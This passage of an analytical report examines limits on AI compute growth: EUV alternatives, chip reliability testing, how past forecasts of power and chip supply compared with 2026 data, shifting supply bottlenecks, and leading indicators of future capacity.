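A method that printed fine patterns without EUV could end chipmakers' dependence on the supply of EUV mirrors. Mask makers already use electron beams, which can draw finer lines than EUV machines print, but a beam draws a pattern piece by piece. Suppose a beam tool delivers one microampere of current, the coating on the wafer needs 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, and the pattern covers half the wafer. One layer then takes about three hours, compared with 16 seconds on ASML's current EUV machine at its rated speed. Replacing one EUV machine would take nearly 700 such tools.

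Nanoimprint lithography needs no complex optics because it presses a patterned stamp into a soft layer. But the stamp touches the wafer, so a single particle can damage the stamp and spoil many chips. Aligning one layer with the next is also difficult. AI might solve these problems with better materials or control software. Chipmakers would then have to qualify the new method and redesign their processes around it.

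EUV lithography took roughly eight years to get from the first working machines to mass production. If AI halved that time, a new lithography method that first worked in 2028 would reach mass production in about 2032. Its makers would also need new factories, though they could build them during development.

A more sensitive coating for EUV lithography could help sooner, because fabs could use it on the machines they already have. It would need less light, so each machine could expose more wafers an hour. But the amount of light reaching each spot varies randomly, and with less light, more of the tiny features fail to print. AI could search for coatings that reduce this problem, but engineers would still have to test each good candidate on real wafers.

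### Faster qualification

Chipmakers also have to show that chips from a new process will last. They already compress years of use into weeks by running chips hot, which speeds up many kinds of wear. A standard formula estimates how much faster the chips age:

speed-up = e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the energy barrier of the wear process, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip meant to run at 55°C ages about 78 times faster at 125°C. A 1,000-hour test, which takes about six weeks, then represents nearly nine years of use at 55°C.

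For a chip that normally runs at 85°C, the same test represents only about 13 months of operation, so engineers may also raise the voltage or test for longer. They can't keep adding heat, because above some temperature chips fail in ways that would never occur in normal use.

AI could shorten these tests by recognising early signs of wear, such as a slight slowing of the transistors, instead of waiting for chips to fail. To do this reliably, it would need records of similar chips tested to failure. Such records exist for established processes but not for a new one, so the first chips from a new kind of fab would probably still need the full test.

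## Forecasts of compute built on lead times, and how they have fared

Forecasters estimate future compute mainly by extending the growth curve or by counting the machines on order, the sites with permits and the fabs under construction.

Counting should work better over periods shorter than the lead time. Most fabs that will open before 2029 are already under construction, so a forecaster can find nearly all of them. Counting can also reveal a pause that wouldn't show up in an extrapolated curve. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. The computing power of the largest site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, but in June 2026 Epoch AI found that no site was likely to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

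Counting existing orders gives too low a number for 2030, because companies haven't yet ordered most of what will open that year. Extrapolating past growth works better that far ahead if the causes of that growth persist, though any error in the growth rate compounds each year.

A curve also fails when growth depends on something that can't keep rising. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year and their cost 2.35-fold. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the post considers unaffordable unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending levels off, compute would grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. One reader replied that each year chips improve 1.35-fold, chip output grows 1.65-fold, and the largest training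 run takes a 1.5-fold larger share of all chips. Together these give about 3.3-fold growth a year, but the share can't rise above 100%.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, also from 2025, used the same two rates for chip performance and output. It projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. That implies about 22 million at the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that suppliers had sold by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The match is partly luck, because the forecast's starting stock was too high and its growth rate was too low. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies it started the year at about 7 million.

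### Epoch AI's forecast of August 2024

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use 2e29 operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros), about 10,000 times as many as training GPT-4 took. Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030 for each of four possible limits, and the largest run it would allow.

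| Limit | Largest training run it would allow in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2e29 operations would probably be feasible, and that power would become the tightest limit, followed by chips.

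For power, it started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s drawing about 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last 3 times as long. Power would therefore need to rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts. (Its later forecast with EPRI put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 gigawatts.)

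Epoch AI used growth forecasts from utilities and analysts to see whether anyone could get 6 gigawatts. At 15% a year, American data centres would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 of those gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI, ten times the AI capacity at the end of 2023. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts.

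Epoch AI based its chip estimate on packaging and high-bandwidth memory, whose output it expected to grow 30% to 100% a year. A training run of 2e29 operations would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million.

### The forecast against 2026 data

The power forecast was much too low. Growth from 3 to 30 gigawatts implies about 6.5 gigawatts of American AI capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips sold worldwide by about then would have drawn more than 10 gigawatts on their own. Servers, networks and cooling roughly double that, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. American AI capacity was therefore probably 12 to 15 gigawatts, about twice the forecast,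 though some of the chips were not yet running. If Patel is right that the country is adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026, it will pass 30 gigawatts around the end of the year, about three years earlier than forecast.

Epoch AI had called its assumption conservative. It noted that developers could add a lot of gas or solar power within three to five years if they paid for it, but left this out of the estimate. The utilities and analysts it relied on expected steady growth, but AI companies then bought turbines, fuel cells and whole sites that nobody had planned in 2024.

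The chip forecast did better. TSMC was expected to have packaging capacity of 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. The forecast growth of 30% to 100% would have raised that to between 43,000 and 70,000 a year later. Capacity reached 65,000 to 75,000, according to estimates compiled by Epoch AI. The market for high-bandwidth memory grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, also near the top of the forecast range, though higher prices may account for part of the increase.

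If the compute added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, the world's total will reach about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. The chips for a run of 2e29 operations would then exist more than two years before 2030. Developers may not use them that way, because they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

### A year of lead time for each tenfold rise

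In September 2025 Epoch AI published a more pessimistic argument, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A company can rent chips worth a few million dollars almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year, building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion investment requires new fabs, which take four to five years to build. Lead times therefore grow by about a year with each tenfold increase in scale.

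A long lead time need not slow growth if companies order ahead, but Epoch AI argues that investors won't order very far ahead. The returns are too uncertain for anyone to scale up a thousandfold at once. Investors will instead scale up perhaps tenfold, see what the new compute earns, and then decide whether to continue. The longer each step takes to build, the later they can make that decision.

The effect on yearly growth follows from the rule. If spending would otherwise grow by a factor of g each year, and each tenfold rise adds d years, then

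years for a tenfold rise = 1/log₁₀(g) + d

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's main estimate of d is about a year, but in its closing caveats it compares eight months with four.

| Lead time added per tenfold rise | Years for a tenfold rise | Yearly growth in spending | $15 billion becomes $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 2.2-fold | Late 2030 |
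| 4 months | 3.3 | 2.0-fold | Mid-2031 |
| 8 months | 3.6 | 1.9-fold | Early 2032 |
| 1 year | 3.9 | 1.8-fold | Second half of 2032 |

Epoch AI itself expects the trillion-dollar mark around 2035, because it assumes that delays accumulate as scale increases. That date implies that spending grows only 1.5- to 1.6-fold a year. Compute would still roughly double annually, since chips do about 30% more computation per dollar each year.

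The rule's estimate of building times looks reasonable. xAI installed its first 100,000 H100s in Memphis in four months. Its second site there, Colossus 2, had no working chips in February 2025 and was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Eleven times the computing power was therefore due to take about a year longer, almost exactly as the rule predicts. Fernandes and Rigato's study of Indian projects also suggests that a tenfold rise in cost would lengthen a two-year project by about a year.

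But longer building times haven't yet slowed spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That increase is larger than the 2.2-fold growth the rule was supposed to reduce.

Data for the largest sites are less clear. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to become the largest by computing power in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The trend line gives about 5.3 million for that date, which would put Hyperion about four months behind, although Epoch AI describes it as a return to trend after the pause. The delay could grow, since Epoch AI thinks planned sites are more likely to be late than early.

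The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that investors wait for one step to finish before they pay for the next. Large sites open in stages, so investors can see what the early buildings earn long before the last one opens. At Abilene, Texas, where construction began in 2024, OpenAI had the equivalent of 130,000 H100s running by September 2025 and 510,000 by May 2026, with about a million due in November. Investors can also learn a lot about demand from sales of existing models, without waiting for a new data centre. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

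Companies can also build many sites at once, and ten $3 billion data centres need not take longer to build than one if there are enough workers and equipment. A single developer can increase its compute faster than the industry does by renting a larger share of what already exists. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so they still have room to do this for a few years.

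Spending could still slow for lack of money. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Companies that have to borrow for each expansion depend more on investors' willingness to wait for returns, so long lead times could matter more in 2027 than in 2025.

### How the shortage moved

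In 2023 and 2024 AI companies were short of packaging, the step that joins logic dies and memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the shortage was worst in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. It eased as TSMC raised that capacity almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025.

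The main complaint then became a shortage of power and finished buildings. In a podcast around the start of November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's biggest problem was power and that it might have chips in storage that it couldn't plug in, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*.

Epoch AI's account of 2025 differs in naming memory as the bottleneck. Both accounts can be true, since a cloud company may lack power for the chips it has already bought while Nvidia lacks the memory to make more. Epoch AI found that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's fell from 19% to 15%, which supports the shift from packaging to memory. Memory was still short in November 2026, when *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reported soaring prices for graphics processors.

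Advanced logic is also becoming scarce. AI chips used only about 12% of it in 2025, so their designers could get more by outbidding phone makers. That became harder when several designers wanted more at once. Patel says that when Google asked for extra wafers, TSMC told it to expect perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand still far exceeded supply and that customers kept raising their requests. Wei couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

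Patel explains the sequence by lead times. Suppliers can add packaging lines and data centres fairly quickly, so those shortages ended or eased first. Memory and logic take longer to expand because they need new fabs, which in turn need EUV machines, so the shortage shifts to them. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that logic, packaging and memory have all been in tight supply since 2023, so the shortages have overlapped more than this sequence suggests.

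### Forecasts that name a single limit

Epoch AI predicted in 2024 that power would be the tightest limit on AI compute, and this was true for Microsoft in 2025. But Epoch badly underestimated how much power AI companies would obtain, because it assumed that supply would follow existing plans.

Similar forecasts keep appearing. A 2026 study by the research firm Gartner, described in TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?*, suggests that power demand could halt AI advances within a few years. To support that conclusion, a forecaster would have to show that on-site generation, flexible grid connections and more efficient chips can't close the gap between power supply and demand, and show how high power prices would have to rise before companies stopped buying.

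Patel's 200-gigawatt ceiling for 2030 deserves more weight than most limits based on power supply, because EUV machines have no close substitute. But it also leaves out a way around the limit, making the machines faster.

Companies may not always find a way around shortages, because several of their past solutions, such as converting ordinary DRAM lines and taking wafers from phones, used up spare capacity. A better forecast would estimate each input separately, assume companies can get more of it at a higher price and after a delay, and identify which one runs short. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton similarly argues that estimates of past electricity use now broadly agree, and that the main uncertainty is which constraint, or combination of constraints, will determine how much planned demand becomes real.

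### Signs of supply two or three years ahead

Public information already shows a good deal about supply in 2028 and 2029. The most reliable signs are commitments that would be expensive to cancel.

| Sign | What it helps predict | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's production plans and customers' deposits | New capacity for advanced chips 1–3 years later | Counts of machines miss gains in speed, and buyers may use them for phones |
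| Chipmakers' capital spending and fabs under construction | Wafers 2–3 years later | Higher prices raise spending without adding wafers, and owners can leave a shell empty |
| Firm turbine orders and deposits | Power 2–4 years later | Some orders are duplicates, and many turbines are not for data centres |
| Air permits and signed grid agreements | Which sites can open in 1–3 years | A permit doesn't oblige anyone to build |
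| Data centres under construction | Site capacity 1–2 years later | The building may have to wait for chips or power |

TSMC's capital spending is among the most useful of these signs. According to 张, the company has about 25 projects under way, and analysts' forecasts of its spending in 2027 average $75 billion, with UBS at $90 billion. Even UBS's figure is about 1.45 times this year's spending, while AI needs roughly 1.8 times as many wafers each year as the year before to keep up its recent growth. Spending and wafers don't rise in exact proportion, but the difference suggests that AI will have to keep taking capacity from other products.

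Contracts are another good sign, because a buyer who has promised to pay has a strong reason to take delivery. Patel says Nvidia secured much of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by placing non-cancellable orders before Google or Amazon did. He puts Nvidia's long-term contracts at $90 billion in early 2026. Some memory buyers have reportedly gone further and offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines in them.

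Announcements and applications, such as the requests in the Texas grid queue, are much weaker evidence. Mytton points out that announcing a data centre is a claim on power but doesn't mean anyone will use it. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, likewise calls announced demand a poor guide to durable investment.

Construction is easier to verify. For the record-setting sites, Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true values, and its opening dates to be within three months, about 80% of the time. But its database covers only about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so the data are more useful for predicting the largest site than the total.

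A forecaster who relies on any of these signs can also underestimate future supply, because counting only new fabs and machines leaves out converted production lines, upgrades to existing machines and better chip designs.
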